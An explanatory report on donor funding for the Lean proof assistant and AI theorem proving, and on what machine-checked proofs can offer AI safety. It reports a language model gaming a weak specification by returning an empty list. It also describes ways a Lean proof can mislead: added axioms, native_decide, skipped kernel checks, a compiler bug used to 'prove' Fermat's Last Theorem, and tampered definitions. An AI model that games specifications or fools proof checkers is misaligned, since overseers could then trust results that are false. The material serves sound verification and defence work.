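# Philanthropic Funding of AI for Mathematics and Its Value for AI Safety

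## What are machine-checked proofs, and how could they make AI safer?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a computer program has verified step by step, down to the axioms and rules of logic. Mathematicians use such proofs to settle whether a theorem is true, and engineers use them to show that a program does what its designers intended. Much of the work depends on donors. The most prominent is Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, who funds Lean, a program that checks proofs, and AI that writes proofs in it. Some people who work on AI safety hope to use the same tools to prove that an AI system, or the software around it, stays within stated limits.

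### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

An ordinary mathematical proof is written in prose and skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and a referee judges whether the gaps are harmless. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* recounts how twentieth-century logicians showed that almost all conventional mathematical reasoning can be reduced to such a list. Few people wrote proofs out this way because the results are enormously long. The task is more manageable with a proof assistant, which is software that lets people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, fills in routine detail and checks every step.

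Most of the donations centre on the proof assistant Lean. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and anyone may use and modify it for free. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) has led its development since July 2023. An FRO is a time-limited nonprofit, run like a start-up, that builds one piece of scientific infrastructure. Most of what follows would also apply to other proof assistants, the best known of which are Rocq, Isabelle and Agda.

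Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof, a variant of an example in the tutorial:

```
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  have hp : p := h.left
  have hq : q := h.right
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary propositions, `p` and `q`. It then assumes that "p and q" holds (the symbol `∧` means "and") and labels that assumption `h`. The claim, that "q and p" holds, comes after the last colon. Everything after `:=` is the proof. The second line takes the left half of the assumption, which is a proof of `p`, and labels it `hp`. The third does the same for the right half. The last line joins the two pieces in the opposite order, which proves the claim. If that line had `hp hq` instead, it would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

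The fact is trivial, but Lean checks a hundred-thousand-line proof in the same way. A small part of the program, the kernel, makes the final check, and it is the part that users have to trust. In this example, the statement is one line and the proof is the rest. For hard theorems, the proof is much longer than the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in a sentence but has a proof of hundreds of pages that few people could audit. Once the proof is in Lean, a reader has to check only that the Lean statement means the same thing as Fermat's. Miranda regards this as a form of scalable oversight, the AI safety term for ways people can supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to check directly.

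Mathlib is Lean's shared, community-built library of formalized mathematics. Users import the definitions and theorems they need for a new proof instead of starting from axioms. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, though Lean generated many of those entries automatically. Twenty-eight maintainers decide what goes in.

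AI can be used both to write proofs and to translate claims into Lean. An AI theorem prover writes proofs that a proof assistant can check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for school students, with proofs in Lean. By September 2026, according to a history kept by the Lean FRO, Anthropic had announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Autoformalization is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical or technical text into Lean, a step needed before Lean can check a claim. A translation is faithful if the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Lean cannot test this because it processes only the formal statement. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, which seems right because a reader who sees that Lean accepted the file is likely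 to stop checking.

### Programs as the subject of theorems

A computer program is a precise object, so one can prove theorems about it. Lean's website shows a toy web service that answers requests for two addresses, the home page and `/health`, and replies "not found" to anything else. The theorem beneath it is that, for every string `p`, if the service has an answer for `p`, then `p` is one of those two addresses. A tester could try ten thousand other addresses without finding a fault and still leave some unchecked, whereas the theorem covers every string.

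Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system, as modelled, meets its specification, which is a precise formal statement of what it must or must not do. A specification typically consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The idea is old, but formal verification is rare because proofs have always taken far more labour than the programs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make it a routine part of software engineering. If he is right, the scarce skill will be writing specifications, which are easy to get wrong.

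An obvious specification for a program that sorts lists of numbers is that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 2, a good program returns 1, 2, 3 and meets the specification. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list also meets it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Lean will accept a proof that this useless program meets the specification on every possible input. The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

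The specification must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers, each appearing as many times as before. The course notes *Week 9* write the full specification in Lean, requiring for every list `xs` that `sort xs` is in ascending order and that `sort xs ~ xs`, where `~` means "is a rearrangement of". The empty-list program now fails on any input that contains a number. A program that returns its input unchanged meets the second condition but fails the first. For lists of numbers, the two conditions allow only one correct output per input, and the notes prove that insertion sort, a simple textbook method, always produces it.

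A second clause can still be too weak. F*'s *Case Study*, from a tutorial for another proof-oriented language, deliberately uses a looser one, requiring only that the output have the same members as the input. A program that turned 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2 would pass, even though it dropped a 1.

This has already happened with an AI system writing the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that they met them. One task was to sort a list and remove its duplicates. The specification required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. The model's program returned the empty list, which meets this condition because both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number. Lean accepted the proof. The file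 included an example of the correct output, but only as a comment, which Lean ignores. The researchers also read a random sample of the models' successes, five for each language and source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of the originals. The sample is small and the models date from 2025. Better models will not fix the problem, because the fault is in the specifications, and a stronger prover is if anything more likely to find trivial solutions like the empty list.

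Theorems about working software have the same character. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO in which Claude, a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, at every compression level. The first theorem covered inputs smaller than a gigabyte, and slides from Lean (2026) show a later version that holds for whatever size limit the user sets. No amount of testing could give this guarantee, but the theorem doesn't require the program to make files smaller. A "compressor" that copied its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would also satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which rules out that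 possibility, and de Moura treats testing and proof as complementary.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Developers of AI systems now rely mainly on testing to argue that a system is safe. They and outside experts try to provoke bad behaviour, then fix what they find. Verification-based safety approaches would instead rely on machine-checked proofs that a system meets a safety specification. Dalrymple (2023) argued for this alternative in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative research. He argued that testing alone will not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI, which may find and exploit situations that no human tester has thought of. He also found that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

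*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known version of the idea its name and three-part form. The paper, whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, groups several earlier plans under one label. It criticizes reliance on testing, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. In place of tests, it proposes a quantitative guarantee, which needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

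The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs, but most people care about outcomes, such as whether a medical system harms a patient. Some tasks need a larger model than others. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, they suggest a model of the human body.

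No such model will be exactly right, and the guarantee is meant to account for that uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system behaves safely for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system behaves safely with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that is about 37%, so the guarantee is nearly worthless even though the proof is still valid. A world model for a long-running system would have to be extremely accurate, or cautious enough to allow for every way that people and other hard-to-predict things might behave.

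The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write specifications, for instance that a robot does not collide with anything. "This chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice harms someone depends on an open-ended set of facts about them, and people disagree about what counts as harm. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on a scale from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Nobody has a specification close to the top of that scale, and it is disputed how far up proofs can be useful. People get even the sorting specification wrong, though it has only two clauses and everybody knows what sorting means.

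The verifier produces the guarantee, which can be as weak as the result of running tests. The authors accept three forms as strong: a measured bound on how much of the system's possible behaviour went unchecked, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a proof short enough for people to read. An ordinary formal proof belongs with the second, since it puts the probability of failure at zero *relative to the world model*. The authors point out that finding such a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people need not follow it themselves.

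Lean supplies most of this third part. It checks proofs, and AI theorem provers increasingly find them. For the other two parts, it provides a language and, through Mathlib, ready-made definitions, including a good deal of probability theory. These are useful, but people still have to write the model itself, such as a model of the human body, and decide which harms to rule out. De Moura acknowledges this when he asks who decides what "correct" means for a voting system or an AI safety monitor, and he hopes that formal specifications will at least make the answer public. Lean comes closest to covering all three parts for software, because there the "world" is largely the program itself.

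The proposal has had some official uptake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, which includes formally verified code, world models with formal guarantees, and building systems from smaller verified components. Lean is directly relevant to the first and third.

### From a donation to a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues sketched a way to improve theorem proving. One AI model would translate statements from the mathematical and computer-science literature into formal language, another would try to prove them, and each success would become training material for both. They thought this system would be fairly safe to build because it would interact only with a proof checker and would know little beyond mathematics and computer science.

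AI theorem proving has since developed differently. DeepMind trained AlphaProof as a specialist, but the zlib proofs came from a general-purpose model that can also write email and browse the web. The argument that a prover's narrowness is reassuring does not extend to such a model.

Machine-checked proofs also help make AI more capable in general. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend proof assistants to AI researchers because they verify reasoning and give automatic feedback. An AI system can attempt a million proofs and learn, with no human grader, which ones were right. Few other subjects offer such a clear training signal. The tools that donors pay for therefore also produce more capable AI, which companies want whether or not anyone ever proves an AI system safe.

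The case for counting a gift to Lean as a gift to AI safety therefore depends on the money producing better tools, the tools producing proofs, and some of those proofs amounting to guarantees about AI systems or the software that contains them. The last step also requires the world model and the specification, which Lean does not provide. Better tools and a large supply of proofs can make AI more capable without that step, even if the proofs are about prime numbers.

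## Who pays for Lean and AI theorem proving, and why?

For several years only two people added code to Lean: its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Sebastian Ullrich, a student from Karlsruhe. In autumn 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Charles Hoskinson, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. No later single gift of known size has matched it. Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy, became the centre's director.

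Hoskinson's money went to a university, and Lean's developers still had no organization supporting them. A week after his gift, Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations, asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into one.

### The Lean FRO and its five-year limit

Focused research organizations (FROs) are meant for work that suits neither universities nor start-ups. University researchers need publications, and journals have little interest in a paper about clearer error messages. Start-ups need revenue, which is hard to earn from software that anyone may copy for free. Adam Marblestone, who pioneered the FRO model, co-founded Convergent Research in 2021 with core funding from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Convergent helps each FRO with operations and governance.

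The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York grant-maker with a long record of supporting open-source software, agreed to fund a team to improve Lean. According to the grant record, *Convergent Research* (2023), Lean still needed a great deal of work on automation, scale and ease of use, and Sloan had found "years ago" that academic structures and incentives suit such work badly. The team would include product, project and community managers, whom research grants rarely fund, as well as engineers and mathematicians.

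De Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023. Sloan contributed $1,967,868, Simons Foundation International contributed $5 million, and the Simons Foundation added what it calls "related support" without giving a figure. The Lean FRO also thanks the Richard Merkin Foundation and Convergent as funders, without listing amounts. De Moura says Lean had been a research project that produced papers, until its users multiplied and began to expect a finished product. He told the Simons Foundation that "without this money, it would be impossible to run."

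He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the FRO's work fits his description. Its stated mission covers scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation. In August 2025, as it began its third year, it released a new compiler and `grind`, a command that finds many routine proof steps automatically. Lean was already ten years old when the FRO began, so the donors paid for a faster, better documented and more automated version of it. Convergent Research's claim in *About us* that FROs deliver public goods "that would not be produced any other way" is therefore too strong for Lean.

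The FRO is due to disband after five years, around the middle of 2028, and a permanent nonprofit foundation is to take over. Sloan's 2023 record includes this plan. The Simons Foundation cites the foundations behind the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language as the models. Companies that depend on Linux and Rust pay a large part of those foundations' costs through membership fees, so a similar Lean foundation would probably rely more on companies and less on philanthropists. This shift may already have begun, because Amazon is now the largest donor in the FRO's history.

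### Gerko, XTX and the AI for Math Fund

Alex Gerko's firm, XTX Markets, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments. The firm came to this field through AI more than through Lean. Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported that XTX gave $9.2 million in December 2024 to start the AI for Math Fund. The fund is managed by Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs time-limited funds for donors and has experts run them. Tom Kalil, the nonprofit's chief executive, described the ultimate goal as a digital copilot for mathematicians, like the ones programmers already had.

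At the fund's launch, Renaissance Philanthropy invited proposals in four categories. One was production-grade software, including tools for autoformalization, proof generation and the "synthesis of verifiable code", meaning AI that writes programs that can be proved correct. The others were open datasets of theorems and proofs, field building (such as textbooks and courses), and high-risk "breakthrough ideas". A proposal also had to be unlikely to happen without the grant. Grant-makers call this additionality: the share of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the grant. In its list of winners, Renaissance Philanthropy gave a reason to expect additionality: no single academic or industry lab has the incentive to do such projects, even though the whole field would gain from them.

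The fund made its first awards on 17 September 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Insights*. The 29 grants totaled $18 million, nearly double the fund's size at launch, and averaged about $620,000. Some teams set out to formalize research-level papers. Others connected Lean to existing mathematical software, such as the algebra program Macaulay2 and LMFDB, a large online database of objects from number theory. Researchers at the University of Cambridge received a grant for more speculative work on AI architectures that represent an unfinished proof in a way that reflects the structure of the mathematics, whereas today's copilots mostly treat it as text.

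Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) announced a further $13.5 million in a press release, bringing the fund to $31.5 million. The release is dated 5 March 2025, but the year is a misprint for 2026, since the release looks back on the 2025 winners and sets a deadline of 30 March 2026. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants and $3 million for micro-grants and other field building. Second-round grants run from $100,000 to $1 million and last one to two years. At the first round's average size, $10.5 million would pay for about seventeen grants.

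Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page lists August 2026 as the decision date for the second round but links only to the first 29 awards, so the second round's $10.5 million counts as committed money without known recipients. The fund also accepts applications at any time for seed grants of up to $100,000, and in the summer of 2026 it offered students $20,000 to $30,000 to spend ten weeks with one of the 2025 teams.

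Every recipient must make code, datasets and other outputs openly available, which suits both mathematicians and AI companies. One of the fund's stated aims is to increase the size, diversity and quality of the datasets "required for training AI models", and OpenAI or Google can train on a public dataset as easily as a university can.

Gerko made his best-known gift to Lean itself in July 2025, giving $10 million of his own money, half to the Lean FRO and half to Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the FRO's half pays for features that let people work with Lean in something closer to ordinary language, and for a better connection between formal and informal mathematics. This became an interface that uses AI and mixes prose with Lean code.

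Mathlib's half paid for the Mathlib Initiative, which Renaissance Philanthropy houses and which officially began in September 2025. Volunteers had been reviewing every contribution to the library and could not keep up with its growth, so the initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work. Reviewing was a sensible thing to fund because Lean can check that a contribution is correct, but a person still has to judge whether its definitions are the right ones and whether it belongs in the library. AI systems that write Lean quickly make the review queue longer. The money is also meant to add "definitions useful for programming", a small part of the gift that is directly relevant to verified software.

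XTX Markets funds several related projects. In December 2024 it gave €3 million to Project Numina, which planned to release open-source reasoning models and a public database of up to a million formal problems and proofs (Silicon Canals, *Project Numina Receives €3m Research Grant From XTX Markets*). XTX Markets also runs the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, which awards cash prizes to AI that solves olympiad problems, whether or not it uses a proof assistant. The second round included national-olympiad-level problems, and the third offered $2.2 million.

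The most recent grant came in October 2026, when XTX gave Imperial College London £5 million for a Langlands Lab led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The Langlands program is a set of conjectured links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. According to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026), the lab aims to prove new results and verify them in Lean, write papers that other mathematicians can follow, and build free interactive tools for exploring proofs.

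### Companies join the donors

Harmonic, a start-up whose AI theorem prover Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, gave the Lean FRO $300,000 in February 2026. Aristotle relies on Lean to check its answers, so the money helps maintain a tool that Harmonic uses for free. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls the gift an investment and Lean the "backbone" of the company's mission.

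In July 2026, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, promised the Lean FRO "substantial, long-term financial support" and described it as the largest donation in the FRO's history. They didn't state the amount, but it must be more than the $5 million that Simons Foundation International and Gerko had each given. "Long-term" suggests that Amazon will pay it over several years.

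Amazon uses Lean internally and could have developed its own version. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Cook and Bice give two reasons for not doing so. Customers, auditors and regulators will trust a proof more readily if they can inspect the tools behind it, and outside contributors add libraries that Amazon can use. De Moura, the FRO's chief architect, is also a senior principal applied scientist at Amazon Web Services, so the largest donor employs the person who leads the project. This need not distort its work, but it is a reason to watch how the future foundation chooses its board.

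OpenAI and Anthropic became donors in October 2026, after an embarrassment for OpenAI. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. One used +1 where the paper's convention called for −1, and the other two relied on the same construction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with material in Lean. Many mathematicians were angry for reasons that had little to do with the error. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody in the field had requested the manuscripts, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

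On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with AI. The sum includes both money and resources such as computing and access to models. OpenAI is contributing $5 million. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) found no amounts for the other two partners, but 凤凰网 puts Anthropic's contribution at $5 million, including computing and use of its Claude models. If that is right, the Simons Foundation's share is about $5 million.

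It is unclear how much of this will reach formalization. The foundation will choose among proposals, and the plans that EconoTimes describes cover workshops, conferences and standards for reviewing AI-assisted results, but include no sum for Lean. Workshop participants could still formalize proofs. At a workshop the Simons Foundation held in New York in June 2025, 57 young researchers worked with Lean for two weeks and completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers had been working towards that proof at weekends. On 19 October the foundation also opened a call for *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), with a deadline of 1 December.

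### How much money there is

The table lists the gifts in order of date.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson | Carnegie Mellon University | $20 million | Autumn 2021 | A centre focused on Lean |
| Simons Foundation International | Lean FRO | $5 million | 2023 | Launch of the FRO |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Convergent Research, for Lean | $1,967,868 | 2023 | Open-source proof software for research, applications and education |
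| Richard Merkin Foundation | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | By 2025 | Not stated |
| XTX Markets, as founding donor | AI for Math Fund | $31.5 million ($9.2 million at launch, $18 million by September 2025) | December 2024 to March 2026 | AI tools, datasets and training for mathematicians |
| XTX Markets | Project Numina | €3 million | December 2024 | Public database of formal problems and proofs; open reasoning models |
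| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO | $5 million | July 2025 | Natural-language features for Lean |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib | $5 million | July 2025 | A larger library and faster review |
| Harmonic | Lean FRO | $300,000 | February 2026 | Formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
| Amazon | Lean FRO | Undisclosed | July 2026 | Proof tools for every developer; verified AI agents |
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | Mathematicians, by application | $15 million in money and resources | October 2026 | Checking, understanding and extending AI results |
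| XTX Markets | Imperial College London | £5 million | October 2026 | AI-assisted research in number theory, with results verified in Lean |

The dollar gifts of known size add up to $68.8 million, excluding the $15 million effort, which is only loosely connected to Lean. The grants to Numina and Imperial bring the total to a little under $80 million over five years, or a little under $95 million with the $15 million effort included. These are commitments, and the recipients have certainly not spent all of the money.

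If XTX supplied all of the AI for Math Fund, Gerko and XTX account for about $51 million, or roughly two-thirds of the smaller total. The fund's statements imply that it did, but they call XTX only the "founding donor", and Bloomberg's report confirms only the first $9.2 million. Either way, Gerko and his firm matter more to this field than any other donor, and a change in his interests would leave a large gap in its funding.

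The Lean FRO itself has received much less, $12.3 million in gifts of known size. Amazon's gift brings the total above $17 million, but its exact size is not public. The total also excludes contributions from the Merkin Foundation and Convergent, and the Simons Foundation's "related support". For comparison, according to Lean's website, the start-up &Truth raised $70 million in seed funding in the autumn of 2026 for software verification with Lean, almost as much as all the donors together had disclosed.

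Governments also pay for this work. The US National Science Foundation funds a three-year pilot institute for AI and mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon, according to Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing*. Avigad directs this institute too.

Whether funders of safety research have also paid for Lean matters for any link with AI safety. Two such funders, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), appear on Convergent's list of funders. But the list has nearly fifty names, covers all of Convergent's projects, from brain mapping to climate research, and does not match donors to projects. Of the almost $400 million Convergent has raised, $12.3 million, or about 3%, is known to have gone to Lean, so a name on the list is weak evidence of a gift to Lean.

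The Lean FRO's own list of funders includes neither organization, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits Amazon and Harmonic, which certainly gave. Slides from 2025 by Breitner, a member of the FRO's team, are better evidence. They list five funders (Simons Foundation International, Sloan, Merkin, Gerko and Convergent), and because Amazon and Harmonic had not yet given anything, that list may well have been complete. The most likely explanation is that the two safety funders paid for other projects. They could still have helped Lean indirectly, since Convergent has put its own money into the FRO and some of that money may have come from them.

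### What the donors say they want

Most funders want better mathematics. Sloan's grant was meant to make mathematics "more reliable, searchable, understandable, and accessible", and its grant record describes proofs so long that even famous mathematicians are not quite sure of them. Gerko said at the launch of the AI for Math Fund that he wanted "to give mathematicians the tools they need to advance the field". The mathematician Terence Tao, who advises the fund, hoped for kinds of collaboration that had not been possible before. OpenAI says it hopes its $5 million will help turn progress in AI into deeper human understanding.

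Many of the same donors also want more capable AI, and they do not treat the two aims as separate. Simon Coyle, XTX's head of philanthropy, called open-source models for mathematical reasoning "an important next step" when he announced the grant to Numina. The announcement of Gerko's $10 million describes a larger Mathlib as a source of datasets and infrastructure for future AI tools. Harmonic is the most direct about its goal, which is "mathematical superintelligence", shortened to "MSI" in the title of its announcement.

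Kalil's statement at the fund's launch comes closest to connecting the money with verification. He said that AI and mathematics together could advance fundamental mathematics, "the reasoning capability of AI systems, and the synthesis of verifiable code". Better reasoning is a gain in capability, while verification-based safety needs the synthesis of verifiable code. Kalil listed both as benefits and did not suggest that they might conflict. The word "safety" does not appear in the launch announcement, Sloan's grant record, Harmonic's announcement or the announcement of Gerko's $10 million.

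Amazon is the exception. Cook and Bice wrote that the most exciting thing about Lean for them was its promise for "agentic safety", the safety of AI agents that move money, approve claims and operate infrastructure. Amazon already sells a service that keeps AI agents within boundaries set by the customer, and it uses Lean to prove properties of the language in which customers write those boundaries. So the company has a commercial reason to care about safety, by which it means, fairly narrowly, that an agent should do only what its owner has authorized. In the same announcement, Cook and Bice also praised proofs in Lean as a key method for training better AI models.

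They also overstate what proof can do. Cook told Computer Weekly that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a gap in an agent's policy authorizes something its designers never intended, and that formal verification removes this risk by proving that no such gap exists. It can do that only if someone has written down what the designers intended, and people can get that wrong, as they do with sorting. Proof would still catch many gaps, because stating a general rule such as "this agent never reads payroll data" is easier than thinking of every request that might break it.

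Donors may have reasons for giving that they do not announce. XTX Markets is itself an AI company, with a research cluster of more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. It has also profited from other companies' AI. Its *News* page links to a Financial News story about the firm looking for "AI gems after striking gold with Anthropic". Nothing suggests that Gerko funds Lean to raise the value of an investment, and gifts of this size would be a slow way to do it. But the firm profits when AI becomes more capable, which matters to readers who hope its giving will favour safety over capability.

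The explicit argument for the fund as a safety project came from outsiders on an online forum about AI risk. When someone posted the launch announcement there, the first commenter doubted that advancing AI for mathematics was desirable. Another replied that it was "critical for guaranteed safe AI" and less risky than most ways of making AI more capable. A third thought that guaranteed-safe AI was too speculative to justify the money, and that the fund would mainly draw mathematically gifted people into work on AI capabilities.

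Donors' intentions do not fully determine the effects of their funding. A faster Lean helps cryptographers and number theorists equally, whoever paid for it. Intentions matter more when a fund has to choose between proposals, because a panel looking for new mathematics has no particular reason to prefer a library for reasoning about AI agents to one for algebraic geometry. The AI for Math Fund could support either under its rules, but its first condition is that a project apply AI and machine learning to mathematics, so applicants proposing software work must show how it meets that condition.

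## How does Lean check a proof written by an AI that nobody trusts?

Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anybody will read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes what happened when the company asked him to examine it. He put the files in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete everything else on the machine. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

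Buzzard didn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or follow its argument, but he did have to trust some other software. Several people found bugs in that software in the summer of 2026.

### From source text to verdict

A much smaller theorem goes through the same steps. The definition of an odd number below comes from de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

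theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := by
  exists 1
```

Under the definition, `n` is odd if there is some `k` for which n = 2k + 1. The last line is a tactic, a command that carries out part of a proof, and it proposes 1 as the value of `k`.

A person or an AI writes this source text. Lean's elaborator then translates it into Lean's core language, filling in what the author left out, such as what `+` means for natural numbers and which rule justifies each step. It produces an exact statement and a proof term, which is the entire proof as one expression. Here the term is roughly `Exists.intro 1 (Eq.refl 3)`, which contains the number 1 and a proof that 3 equals 2 × 1 + 1, because both sides evaluate to 3.

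The kernel receives the statement and the term, but not the source text. It computes what the term proves and compares that with the statement. If a faulty tactic had put 2 where the 1 is, the kernel would calculate 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and reject the proof. De Moura uses this same mistake to argue that "you only need to trust the small kernel."

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) states the principle more generally: users need not trust a proof assistant's automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that the automation produces. The kernel checks an AI theorem prover's output the same way it checks a tactic's. It accepts or rejects the proof based only on the term, whether the AI reasoned well, guessed or tried to cheat.

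Lean stores the checked terms in compiled files. A separate tool can export them in a simple format, and an independent program, written by different people in a different programming language, can then recheck them. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean has had a single command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox since version 4.35.0.

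The export matters because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to write tactics, but metaprograms can do anything a program can do, including interfere with the kernel running beside them. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead. It treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This is a sensible default even for people who think well of the model, since they can't tell from the outside whether its proofs are honest.

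In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, sorted the ways Lean can mislead a user into three classes. A theorem may rest on an added axiom or an unfinished step, the kernel may have a bug, or a bug in the elaborator may make the source read differently from what the kernel checks.

### Added axioms and skipped checks

The simplest way to cheat is to assume what one has to prove. Lean lets any user declare a new axiom or write `sorry` in place of a step to be finished later. It treats `sorry` as an axiom too, so the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, reveals both. Three axioms are standard, and any other needs an explanation. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the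 same fraction.

*Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that Lean's `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, can miss axioms reached through certain imported definitions. The paper uses its own script, which follows every dependency from scratch. The fault was in the listing, and the kernel was sound on this point.

Some extra axioms come from a legitimate shortcut. A tactic called `native_decide` settles a calculation by running compiled code, and Lean accepts the answer as an axiom without having the kernel repeat the work. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relies on this shortcut and reports that it is a hundred to a thousand times faster than the kernel. However, the reader must also trust the compiler and everything the compiled code uses. Using a toy program whose compiled version was out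 of date, the researchers got Lean to accept a proof of `False`, the proposition that has no valid proof. Because any statement follows from `False`, Lean would then accept a proof of anything. The researchers then wrote a second proof of their main result that uses only the kernel.

With help from GPT-5.6, the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean's compiled code for handling text to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). A Lean developer opened a fix about 90 minutes after the report. A reader could have caught the problem by running `#print axioms`, which showed a fourth axiom with `native_decide` in its name.

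A cruder trick skips the kernel by using an internal Lean function that stores a theorem with kernel checking turned off. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, reports that the tools' ordinary proof check accepts a "theorem" of `False` stored this way. A program that replays every stored declaration through the kernel rejects it.

*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by a hobbyist named Sonny, presents seven tiny files that all build without an error. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. The axiom list and strict rules about axioms expose two of the fakes, and a replay exposes one more. The other three pass every automatic check, including an independent kernel, because they tamper with definitions, so a person has to read the definitions.

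### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug is harder to notice because the source looks clean and the axiom list contains nothing unusual. Lean's website has overstated the kernel's reliability by advertising that it "guarantees absolute correctness".

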